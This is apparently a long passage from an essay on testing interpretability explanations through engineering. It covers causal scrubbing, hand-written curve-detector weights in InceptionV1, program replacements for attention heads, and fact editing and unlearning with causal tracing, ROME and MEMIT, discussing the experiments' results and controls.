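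The bracket checker can show how an explanation might pass scrubbing but fail the engineering test. Its counting heads supposedly use the proportion of opening brackets. Changing one opening bracket to a closing one lowers that proportion from 0.5 to 0.475 in a balanced string of 40 brackets, but only to 0.4975 in a string of 400. The depth head wouldn't catch this error, because it counts from the right, where extra closing brackets only add depth. So if the explanation is correct and holds for longer strings, the network should detect this kind of error less reliably as strings get longer. An engineer might therefore redesign it to keep a running total instead of a proportion.

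Scrubbing the original network on short strings can't show whether the redesign would work. The explanation could recover 100% of the performance on those strings, and the redesign could still fail because the new network learns another method and never uses the total. An explanation can accurately describe what training produced without explaining why training produced it. Self-repair can also weaken an edit, as when the backup heads in GPT-2 small take over from deleted name mover heads.

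An explanation can pass the engineering test and still score very low on faithfulness. Deleting one direction makes chat models stop refusing, as the explanation of refusal predicted. But if someone kept that direction and ablated everything else, the model couldn't write a sentence, so it couldn't refuse either. The explanation identifies where to intervene but leaves out nearly all of the computation that makes the intervention work.

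An explanation may even be false and still lead to a successful change. Suppose an engineer thinks the bracket checker fails on long strings because it forgets the early brackets, and so gives it extra memory. The new network might do better because it uses the memory to keep a count, which the engineer never thought of. Scrubbing could reveal the mistake, since the forgetting hypothesis implies that swapping early brackets at random wouldn't affect the original network's performance, when in fact it would ruin it.

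Stanford AI Lab also describes interchange intervention training, which turns a hypothesis into a training method. The network is trained to get the ordinary answers right and also to output 14 when it receives the swapped activation, which pushes it to work as the interpretation graph does. If training succeeds, it shows that a network can work that way and perform well, but not that the original network did. The method is therefore good for building an interpretable network, but it is a poor check on an explanation of an existing one.

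Barez and colleagues propose measuring the practical value of an explanation directly, as the chance that people fix an error with the explanation minus the chance that they fix it without the explanation. This measure includes a baseline, which faithfulness scores lack. But if the fix fails, it may be hard to tell whether the explanation was wrong or the engineer chose a bad learning rate or made a programming mistake.

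Causal scrubbing is better than ablation at locating the fault in an explanation. It also leaves researchers less room to choose a flattering test, because the hypothesis determines which activations can be swapped. In the bracket-checking network, dropping the detailed claim about the depth head raises the score from 72% to 88%, while dropping the one about the counting heads raises it only to 84%. Anyone planning to modify that network would do well to re-examine the depth head first.

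## Rebuilding curve detectors by hand

The most literal way to build something from an explanation is to rebuild the part it explains. Someone who understands how a group of neurons works should be able to write the weights by hand, without training, and get neurons that behave the same way. A team at OpenAI tried this with neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers designed in 2014.

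InceptionV1 sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds and household objects. It is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Nobody trained it to find curves, but *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes ten neurons in layer 3b that respond to curved lines and boundaries, each at its own orientation. The researchers expected to understand these neurons in a week, but spent months on them.

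### What the neurons respond to

Much of the work concerned one of the ten, neuron 379. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. The images that activated it most were nearly all curves at the expected orientation. But the neuron fires only about 11% of the time, and usually weakly, often on images where Cammarata had seen no curve. To allow for this, the team weighted each activation level $a$ by $a \cdot p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is how often that level occurs. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. That is a lot to attribute to error, though visualisations of what had activated the neuron did show faint curves in many of those images.

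Drawings gave cleaner results because the researchers could vary one property at a time. Some simple drawn curves excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour, brightness and texture had little effect. When the researchers rotated a curve, one neuron's response faded as its neighbour's grew. However, barely visible changes in a drawing could move an activation by several standard deviations.

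### From edges to curves

Layer 3b is the fifth layer of the network. The first layer consists largely of Gabor filters, striped patterns of weights that each respond to edges at one orientation. Later neurons combine edges into rough lines, and rough lines into cleaner lines and small curves. Layer 3a, just before 3b, already has curve detectors, but they also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, which the detectors in 3b do not.

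At each step, a weight is positive where the earlier feature lies along the tangent of the curve. For example, a detector for an arc shaped like the top of a circle has positive weights from rising-line detectors on the left, level-line detectors in the middle and falling-line detectors on the right. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) shows this in the 5×5 grid of weights between an early curve detector and a later one, where the strong positive weights trace a curve. Curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation inhibit the neuron.

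In symbols, a detector for orientation $\theta$ at position $q$ computes roughly

$$y_\theta(q) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{\phi,\,p} w_\theta(\phi,p)\; x_\phi(q+p)\Big)$$

where $x_\phi(q+p)$ is the activation of the earlier detector for orientation $\phi$ at an offset $p$, and $b$ is a constant. The ten detectors are approximately rotated copies of one another:

$$w_{\theta+\alpha}(\phi+\alpha,\; R_\alpha p) = w_\theta(\phi,p)$$

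Here $R_\alpha$ rotates the offset by the angle $\alpha$, so the weights for one orientation determine the weights for all the others. Most of the earlier line and edge detectors come in rotated families too.

This account simplifies the network in two ways. Some connections pass through a narrower intermediate step, which Olah and colleagues multiply out, ignoring one nonlinearity. The account also leaves out many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

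### Writing the weights

Chris Olah, who led the project, wrote a small Python program that set every weight of a new network according to these rules, so none came from training. The program covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, from edges up to curves (Olah, 2020, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*). Rohin Shah, who summarised the project in the Alignment Newsletter, puts the total at around 50,000 parameters and adds that Olah set them without looking at the original network. Shah also estimates that symmetry cuts the amount to be understood by a factor of about 50, which would leave the explanation to account for about a thousand weights, with the rest following by rotation.

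The team called this a clean-room reimplementation, after the practice of having programmers rewrite software from a specification without access to its code. The comparison is a little generous, because clean-room programmers have normally never seen the original code, and Olah had been studying these neurons since 2018. Still, 50,000 numbers are too many to memorize, and a short program that generates them has to rely on general rules.

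In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then showed the handmade and learned detectors the same drawn curves. The handmade detectors' responses approximated those of the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the tangent rule, repeated over five layers, is enough to produce a curve detector with about the right tuning.

A close match between the activations of the handmade and learned neurons on drawings doesn't show how well the handmade ones would preserve InceptionV1's accuracy on photographs. Testing that requires removing the learned neurons, measuring the drop in accuracy, and then measuring what fraction of the drop the handmade neurons recover when put in their place. Later layers use the curve detectors to build circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, and these layers might depend on responses to fur or shadow, which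 the drawings don't include.

One reason to expect a gap is that, as Shah notes, the handmade detectors were not robust to colours and textures, whereas the learned ones are. The team had tested for this robustness, so they included it in their description of what the neurons do, but their description of how the neurons work did not account for it. Some of the small weights that nobody understood may be responsible. Building and running the algorithm exposed this omission. Reading the large weights could not have done so, because they do form a sensible curve-detecting algorithm.

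The list of neurons was incomplete as well. *Curve Detectors* reports two large gaps in the range of orientations that the ten neurons cover, and suggests that neurons responding to two different orientations help fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors in these gaps, spread across neurons that had not been understood before. Someone who rebuilt only the neurons that looked like curve detectors would have left these out.

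### Would any curve filter have done?

Curves are simple enough that people can design detectors for them without studying a neural network. *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape* describes a model of how human vision might encode shapes. Its basic unit, the "arclet", is three Gabor filters placed along a circular arc. Arclets come in six sizes, with thirteen curvatures at each size. Nothing in the design comes from InceptionV1, but an arclet would surely respond to drawn curves at the right orientation and respond less as the curves rotate away from it.

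So a rival with no knowledge of the model could probably pass much of the same test. By the reasoning about rivals in the five questions, the match on drawn curves adds only modestly to the evidence that InceptionV1 works as described. Most of that evidence comes from the weights, which anyone can inspect. The handmade network adds a check that the algorithm read off the weights works from start to finish. This check is useful because people often read each line of a program correctly but misjudge what the program does when it runs.

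A harder test would check whether the handmade network reproduces quirks that no designer would include. For example, the learned detectors also respond to small lines sticking out at right angles from the curve, a pattern called combing. The team suggested several explanations, including that the extra lines help to recognise common objects, such as spoked wheels and clocks with marks around the rim, and that combing is a side effect of a convenient way to wire up a line detector from edges. If a handmade network showed combing that nobody had written in, that would favour the wiring explanation, and a bank of arclets would be unlikely to match it by accident. Comparing the neurons in the middle layers would also help, since a generic filter would not be expected to reproduce layer 3a's weak response to curves facing the wrong way.

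Cammarata and colleagues made a prototype that used the network's learned curve detectors to trace curves in photographs. They thought classical algorithms tuned for the task would probably beat it.

### Replacing parts of language models

Language models have no obvious equivalent of a drawn curve, and writing 50,000 weights by hand required a specialist who had studied the network for years. Later researchers have therefore used AI models to write or run the replacements.

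*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) tries to replace part of a model with plain-English explanations. It starts from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but is trained to approximate an MLP layer. Each of the transcoder's features gets a written explanation, which a language model uses to predict how active the feature should be on a given text. Substituting these predictions for the real activations increased the model's loss almost as much as replacing the layer's output with zeros. The explanations may well have been true, but they were far too vague to replace the real activations.

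Code is more precise. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, showed a language model examples of where an attention head attends, and asked for a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, at a cost of about $150. They scored each program by the overlap between the real attention weights $A$ and the predicted ones $\hat A$:

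$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

They then ran three of the models with programs in place of the best-matched heads. The programs determine only where a head attends, and its learned weights still determine what it copies from there. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose by as little as 16%, which corresponds to an increase of about 0.15 in the loss.

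This result is on a much larger scale than the curve detector result, but the controls make it less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the first token and 20% on another word that depends on the sentence. A program that always attends to the first token scores 0.8/1.2, or 67%, even though it misses how the other word depends on the sentence. Many heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token, and Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of their high-scoring programs aren't complex.

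In GPT-2 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting the same heads, at every level of replacement. In TinyLlama, a smaller Llama model, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity more than tenfold after replacing 5–10% of heads, but that mostly shows that a bad replacement does more damage than deletion.

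On multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning, the models lost little when programs replaced 30–40% of their heads. As a control, Hayes and colleagues also deleted heads, and the scores were nearly the same as with replacement until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. These scores therefore can't establish their conclusion that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. With 200 questions per benchmark, the standard error on a score near 50% is also about 3.5 percentage points, so small losses would be hard to see.

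Each explanation is also only loosely tied to the head it was written for. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best-fitting program was one the language model had written for a different head. Choosing from the whole library raised the average overlap from 0.46 to 0.61. This makes for better replacements, but it is closer to matching a head's behavior than to explaining how the head works.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, required exact answers on a much narrower task, choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quote mark. Somani took a model of GPT-2's size, altered it to make its arithmetic easier to verify, and replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs. The modified model chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts. But with both heads removed, it still chose correctly on 1,256, because the rest of the network already had another way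 to do the task.

The remaining 24 prompts are the ones that matter, and the programs initially got only one of them right. Somani then froze the rest of the model and adjusted only the strength of each program head's output, two numbers in all, which corrected the other 23. Freezing the rest was essential, because when Somani had instead retrained all of a tiny model after installing programs, the model recovered its performance by working around them. Any repair that trains a model further after inserting a handmade part carries the same risk, and the repaired model's score won't show whether this has happened.

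Somani then proved that a small circuit containing one of the program heads, run by itself, answers all 1,280 prompts correctly. Without that head, the circuit does no better than a coin toss. The proof covers only the circuit Somani built and those 1,280 prompts, and Somani doesn't claim that the original head worked like the program.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, approach that last problem by starting from the trained weights, whereas Hayes and colleagues start from a guess that fits the attention patterns. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can compute. Huang and colleagues first translate a whole trained transformer into a RASP program, which is faithful but unwieldy, and then use causal interventions to find a small part of the program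 that suffices. The method often recovered short, readable programs from transformers that had learned to handle inputs longer than those in training. These were small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, for which a short program can do the whole job.

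## Editing facts in language models

Replacing an attention head with a program is meant to preserve the model's behavior, while editing a fact is meant to change one answer and leave everything else the same. Suppose an edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. The edited model should complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris", give the same answer to other wordings of the question, and still put Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle.

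Developers want to edit facts in language models because facts go out of date and because models learn some false ones. Retraining a whole model on a correction takes a lot of compute and can damage unrelated knowledge. An alternative is to find where the model stores the fact and change only the weights there. Fact editing can therefore test an explanation of where a fact is stored. If the explanation identifies the right place, an edit there should work, and should work better than the same edit elsewhere.

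### Causal tracing

In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and two colleagues published causal tracing, a method for locating a fact inside a language model, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing it. Both treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle).

Ablation breaks one part of a working run. Causal tracing repairs one part of a broken run:

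1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so that later layers can't tell what the subject is.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token position $t$ and layer $\ell$, put back the activation $v_{(t,\ell)}$ from the first run.

The tracing effect is how much this repair raises the probability of the right answer:

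$$\text{Tracing effect} = p(o_{\text{true}} \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(o_{\text{true}} \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

Here $s_{\text{noise}}$ is the noisy subject, $r$ is the relation and $o_{\text{true}}$ is the correct object.

The Space Needle example comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which studies GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which falls to 0.001 with the noise. Restoring one layer usually has little effect, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers together, ten in this example. If this raised the probability to 0.462, it would recover half of what was lost. Expressing the effect as a fraction lets researchers compare facts that the model recalls with different confidence.

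Averaging over many facts, Meng and colleagues found the largest effects in the early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject (the end of "Needle" in the example). The model seems to retrieve information about a subject once it has read the whole name.

### Writing a new fact into a matrix

Let $k$ be the vector of activations of an MLP layer's neurons. The layer's second matrix $W$ multiplies $k$ to produce the output, $v = Wk$. On the key-value account, this step is a memory lookup in which $k$ is a key that identifies the subject and $v$ carries what the model has learned about that subject.

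A single matrix can hold many key-value pairs. If the keys all have length one and are at right angles to one another, then $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ returns exactly $v_j$ when multiplied by $k_j$, because $k_i^\top k_j$ is zero for every other key. Keys in a real network overlap, so a lookup also returns a little of the other values.

To make the Space Needle edit, ROME reads the key $k$ at the last token of "Space Needle" in a chosen layer. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that position. Finally, it changes the matrix so that the old key produces the new value:

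$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

$C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over the keys that occur in ordinary text, and researchers estimate it from a sample. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, hence the method's name. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$.

The formula also shows where side effects come from. For any other key $k'$, the output moves in the same direction as the edited one, scaled by

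$$\frac{k^\top C^{-1} k'}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

Suppose keys have only two components, which are uncorrelated, and the square of the first averages 100 while the square of the second averages 1. The Space Needle's key is (1,1) and another subject's key is (1,0). If the edit ignored $C$, the other subject's value would move half as far as the Space Needle's. With $C$, it moves about 1% as far, because the edit relies mostly on the second component, which is usually small in other keys. Of all the changes to $W$ that turn $k$ into $v^*$, the edit with $C$ disturbs the layer's usual outputs least.

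The same group's later method, MEMIT, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Park and Jo (2026) give its derivation in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. With the new keys as the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and their target values as the columns of $V_1$, the change to one layer is

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top (C + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where $C$ now also includes a weight that sets how strongly to protect the old associations. This is a least-squares compromise between the new facts and the old ones. MEMIT edits the layers in order, and each takes an equal share of whatever change remains.

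### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default because tracing effects, averaged across facts, are strong near that layer. But when Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, many appeared to be in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range of layers 4–9 where ROME and MEMIT normally edit. If a fact's location matters, edits in this range should work less well on facts that are elsewhere.

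To measure an edit's success, they took the rise in the probability of the new, false answer as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{Rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested from 1 to 25, but not at layer 28, the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, so edits tended to work very slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was near zero.

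They then used regression to predict the rewrite score. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

These numbers need some care. With success rates of 96–99% nearly everywhere, there is hardly any failure for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. A ceiling like this can hide a real relationship. But Hase and colleagues also ran experiments with more room for one to appear. They used four editing methods, including MEMIT and two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning restricted to chosen layers, and they changed the task to make it progressively more like causal tracing:

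- *Tracing Reversal* makes the model give the answer that it gave when the subject was noisy.
- *Fact Erasure* lowers the probability of the true answer.
- *Fact Amplification* raises the probability of the true answer.
- *Fact Forcing* makes the model give the true answer even though the subject is noisy.

Across these tasks and the original one, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

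The relationship was strongest in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points, compared with about 1.5 in the other experiments. The effect is small but statistically significant, and it is plausible because Fact Forcing and causal tracing both involve recovering the right answer from a noisy subject. Erasing or amplifying a fact didn't produce the same relationship, so the noisy input seems to be responsible. However, hardly anyone needs to make a model answer questions about a noisy subject, and even on this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

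The main result also held for a second set of facts, for GPT-2 XL, for a localization method that sets activations to zero, and for scores based on paraphrases and neighbouring facts. All the tests used short English prompts, and neither model was large by current standards.

### What the failed prediction refutes

The experiments refute the idea that an engineer can trace a particular fact to choose the best layer for editing it. Tracing may still correctly identify where information is during a run. Hase and colleagues think that tracing and editing are ways to answer different questions, and they suggest this explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

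The residual stream makes this plausible, because an edit at layer 5 can add enough of "Paris" to outweigh whatever later layers add about Seattle. An edit after the model has retrieved the fact can also override it. But swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages it, so the layer at which information enters the stream ought to matter, and this remains unexplained.

Researchers have often edited a component that they claimed holds some information and taken the resulting change in behaviour as confirmation, but such a change isn't enough to confirm the claim. Hase and colleagues' results show that someone who believed all facts were in layer 17 could edit that layer, succeed more than 96% of the time, and conclude that they were right. As a control, researchers also need to try the same edit at a place where the explanation implies it should fail.

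Tracing is a better guide to which token to edit. ROME works better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens, as the average tracing results suggested. Park and Jo found the same in three models that generate text by a different process. Edits at the last token succeeded 91–96% of the time, compared with 62–68% at the first. But in one of the three models, tracing effects were strongest at the first token, even though edits there succeeded less often.

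The key-value account is also still viable, since ROME and MEMIT edits work and the location results don't contradict it. But it is less clear how much the edits' success supports the account. Any matrix turns input vectors into output vectors, so people can describe it as a store of keys and values. And gradient descent chooses $v^*$ to make the model give the new answer, so the edit would probably work even if the matrix had never held the old fact.

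Paraphrases are a better test, because gradient descent doesn't train on them. If the edit attaches a new value to the subject's key, it should work for any sentence that mentions the subject and asks about the same relation. Park and Jo compared MEMIT with fine-tuning on 500 facts in LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model. They limited how far fine-tuning could move the weights and chose the limit that worked best. Fine-tuning scored higher than MEMIT on the original wording (99% against 91%) but lower on paraphrases (28% against 56%). Recall of neighbouring facts was similar, at 22% and 19%. MEMIT, which is designed around keys and values, therefore beat a simpler baseline on paraphrases, as the account predicts, but it failed on nearly half of them.

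### Editing the lookup step

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they attribute this to how it localizes facts. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer, which favours those that extract a fact from the residual stream and turn it into an answer. If an edit changes only the extraction, the old fact is still in the stream, and a question in another format may elicit it. They therefore predicted that edits to the earlier layers that look up the fact would be more robust.

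Guo and colleagues tested this on three models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One dataset links 1,567 athletes to their sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained linear probes to read the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply over layers 2–7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2–8 in the other two models, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup step.

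The other dataset, CounterFact, which Hase and colleagues used, has answers that are too varied for a probe of this kind. So Guo and colleagues used path patching for this dataset, which corrupts the connection between two components and leaves other connections intact. They first found the components that most directly affect the answer, then the MLPs that most affect those components.

They made the edits by fine-tuning, not with ROME. The loss had one term for the new answers, one for facts that should stay the same, and one for ordinary text:

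$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{injection}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The runs differed in which weights could change. The lookup, causal-tracing and random selections contained the same number of parameters. Guo and colleagues also trained random MLPs, all the MLPs, and the whole model.

On the original prompts, every selection did about equally well, much as one would expect from Hase and colleagues' results. But when the questions became multiple choice, edits to the lookup layers for 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes were the only ones that carried over to a meaningful degree, and they led the other selections by more than 40%. On CounterFact, the lookup edits again held up best under multiple choice. When the edit reassigned every player of one sport to golf, however, most selections did about equally well.

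The difference between the two athlete tasks fits the explanation. Moving every basketball player to golf only requires changing what "basketball" turns into at the output. Changing 16 scattered athletes requires the model to tell them apart from the others, which it does in the lookup layers.

In a related experiment, Guo and colleagues tried to make a model forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows the percentage of these athletes whose sport the model still named correctly (lower is better). It also shows the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam used to check for damage to other knowledge.

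| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching is a faster approximation to the same kind of output-based test. Editing the components it selected removed the answer completely on the original prompt, but the model could still mostly pick it out under multiple choice, as Guo and colleagues had predicted. The lookup edit has a much smaller advantage over training the whole model, though. Guessing among four sports would give 25% accuracy, and ordinary fine-tuning had already brought the model below that. The lookup edit did somewhat better and lost a little less general knowledge.

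Guo and colleagues also tried to undo the edits by retraining the edited models on the correct sports for half of the altered athletes, then testing them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The simpler controls weaken this result too, because edits made by training the whole model, all the MLPs or even random components were similarly resistant to relearning. The test is therefore stronger evidence that causal tracing made edits fragile than that targeting the lookup layers made them robust.

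Probes give more direct evidence about the mechanism. When causal tracing selected the components to edit, a probe could still recover the athlete's original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. On average across the models, the probe detected the original sport less often and the new one earlier after a lookup edit than after an edit to any other selection. In Gemma-2-9B, however, training the whole model, all the MLPs or random MLPs worked nearly as well.

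Guo and colleagues' result is a partial success for the engineering test. They derived a change from an explanation, predicted a particular advantage, and found it on several tasks, with matched numbers of parameters. But for athletes, the lookup layers are also early layers, so it is hard to rule out that an edit there works because every later component receives the altered information. They also chose layers for a whole dataset, so their experiments don't show that locating one particular fact helps anyone edit it.

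### Edits in diffusion language models

Most language models write one token after another. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, and each position can use information from both sides. ROME and MEMIT came from research on the first kind of model, so Park and Jo asked whether the methods' assumptions also hold for diffusion models. They compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with two models of the first kind of about the same size, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

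Causal tracing identified the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject in all four models, though the effects were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Park and Jo then applied a four-layer edit at successive depths in each diffusion model and compared its success with the tracing effect in the same layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

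The 0.98 correlation doesn't contradict the −0.13 from GPT-J, because Hase and colleagues compared facts at a fixed layer, while Park and Jo compared layers after averaging over facts. Park and Jo's result means that tracing can show roughly which layers of LLaDA are good for editing in general. It doesn't show that a fact with an unusual trace needs an unusual edit. In Dream, the correlation was lower because edits kept working well in later layers, where the tracing effect had faded. In the end, Park and Jo chose the layers for each model by trying them.

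The more interesting finding concerns how the models generate an edited answer. When the new answer was one token long, MEMIT succeeded 92% of the time in LLaDA and 97% in Dream, but with four-token answers it succeeded only 27% and 34% of the time. In the two ordinary models, it still succeeded 89% and 95% of the time with four-token answers.

Park and Jo suspected that MEMIT was optimizing for the wrong input. It computes a value $v^*$ that produces the whole answer when every position in the answer is blank. But after the model fills in its first token, the input has changed, and the edit may no longer work. To test this, they took cases where the edited LLaDA predicted every token correctly from blanks, then filled in one correct token. In 33–53% of these cases, depending on the length of the answer, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong.

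The diagnosis suggested optimizing $v^*$ with random parts of the answer already filled in. This raised success on four-token answers from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream. The fix also used more optimization steps, so Park and Jo ran a control in LLaDA with the same number of steps but only blank answers, which reached 39%. Most of the improvement therefore came from filling in parts of the answer, as the explanation had suggested. This is a better example of the engineering test than any result about where facts are stored, and the explanation behind it is about how the models generate answers.

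### Implied facts and large batches

Changing a fact should change whatever follows from it. If Lionel Messi's team becomes Inter Miami, the country where he plays should become the United States. RippleEdits, a benchmark from 2024, tests for consequences like this. Park and Jo ran 100 of its edits, one at a time, and scored the consequences only for edits that had worked on the original question.

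MEMIT made 99 of the 100 edits to Qwen2.5 successfully. The edited model then correctly answered only 39% of questions that combined the new fact with another fact about the new object, and 6% of questions that followed from the logic of the relation (if A becomes B's sibling, B should become A's). In Llama 3, 44 of the edits worked, and the scores were 45% and 19%. Both models always gave the new answer when a question used another name for the same subject. Each type of question covers only some of the edits, so these percentages are rough.

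We would expect roughly this pattern if the key-value account is right. Another name for the subject can produce a similar key, and so retrieve the new value. But a question about B's sibling starts from B, and the edit changed only what the model retrieves for A. A person who learns that A is B's sibling also learns that B is A's, whereas a rank-one edit adds an association in only one direction. The failure therefore mildly supports the account as a description of the memory, but it counts against using such edits to update a model's beliefs.

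Edits can also damage a model's knowledge of other facts about the same subject. After the RippleEdits changes, Llama 3 answered 65% of questions about the subject's other properties correctly and Qwen2.5 answered 41%. Without scores for the unedited models, it isn't clear how many of the errors the edits caused.

Large batches of edits worked better. Park and Jo wrote 500 facts into each model at once, most of them with one-token answers. The new answer appeared in 494 cases in Llama 3, all 500 in Qwen2.5, 454 in LLaDA and 486 in Dream. They then increased the batch to 2,000 facts in the two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, but measured only side effects, not how many edits succeeded. Average scores on six standard benchmarks stayed close to those of the unedited models, and the generated text didn't become repetitive.

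Recall of neighbouring facts in LLaDA went from 17.7% before editing to 17.4% after 2,000 edits, but it was already so low that it had little room to fall. A single batch is also easier than a long series of corrections, because MEMIT can balance all the new facts against one another, whereas a later edit may disturb the keys and values that an earlier one relied on. Guo and colleagues came closest to testing this when they edited 64 facts in four rounds of 16. These edits held up slightly better under multiple choice than 64 edits made together, but four rounds is a short series.

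### Knowing the storage site for certain

Causal tracing might fail as a guide to editing because it locates facts badly. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Storage Is Not Strategy* by changing known sets of weights to plant invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B. Some of these weights belonged to the original network, and others to a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added for fine-tuning.

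Researchers had a very good method for telling which of two sets of weights, one of them an adapter, held each fact. Its AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.981, where guessing gives 0.5. They then tried to make the model forget 36 of the facts by changing either set of weights. Changing the set that held the fact worked better for only 17 of the 36, while changing the adapter worked better for 35.

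The figure of 17 would be unsurprising if each set of weights held about half the facts and one set was nearly always the better place to intervene, because storage and success would then agree about half the time. The experiment shows that how easily the weights can be changed can matter far more to an edit's success than where the fact is stored. It covers only one model, one training objective and artificial facts, but the result is hard to attribute to a failure of the method used to locate the facts.

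Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of the update itself. For a small training step in direction $-u$, restricted to a group of weights $g$, the change in any loss $\ell$ is approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla_g \ell,\; u_g \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Computing this for several losses gives an estimate of how much the step would help the model forget the target and how much it would damage knowledge worth keeping. Their score rewards groups with a large predicted benefit and little predicted damage, and they sometimes revise the selection later in training.

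This way of choosing weights did better than the alternative in 19 of 20 comparisons. But on a scale of forgetting minus damage, it beat choosing weights at random by only 0.005 under one training objective and 0.007 under another. It beat choosing by storage location by 0.033 and 0.162. So on average, random weights did better than the ones that appeared to hold the information. This ranking may not be stable, because the averages come from separate sets of runs and results on a second benchmark varied with the objective and the type of data.

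Training can also move the mechanism. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning. The important connections shifted considerably, even for tasks that the model already did well, and those involving attention shifted much more than those involving MLPs. Someone who finds a circuit and trains only that may therefore freeze parts that the model would have come to use.

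Chen and colleagues tested whether a circuit shows which parts of a model to train. They trained either the 800 components in a circuit or 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP. On arithmetic, both did better than training the whole model, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random selection. The improvement seems to have come from training fewer parameters rather than from using interpretability to choose them. A circuit taken from an already fine-tuned copy of the model was a much better guide, but obtaining it requires fine-tuning the model first.

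The circuit had a slight advantage for removing knowledge of biology. Training the circuit made the model get 73.6% of the targeted questions wrong, compared with 71.6% for training random components and 68.5% for training everything. Chen and colleagues think localization looks useful in research on facts because facts depend mainly on MLPs, which change less during training. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' success with lookup MLPs, though a two-point lead over random components is weak evidence.

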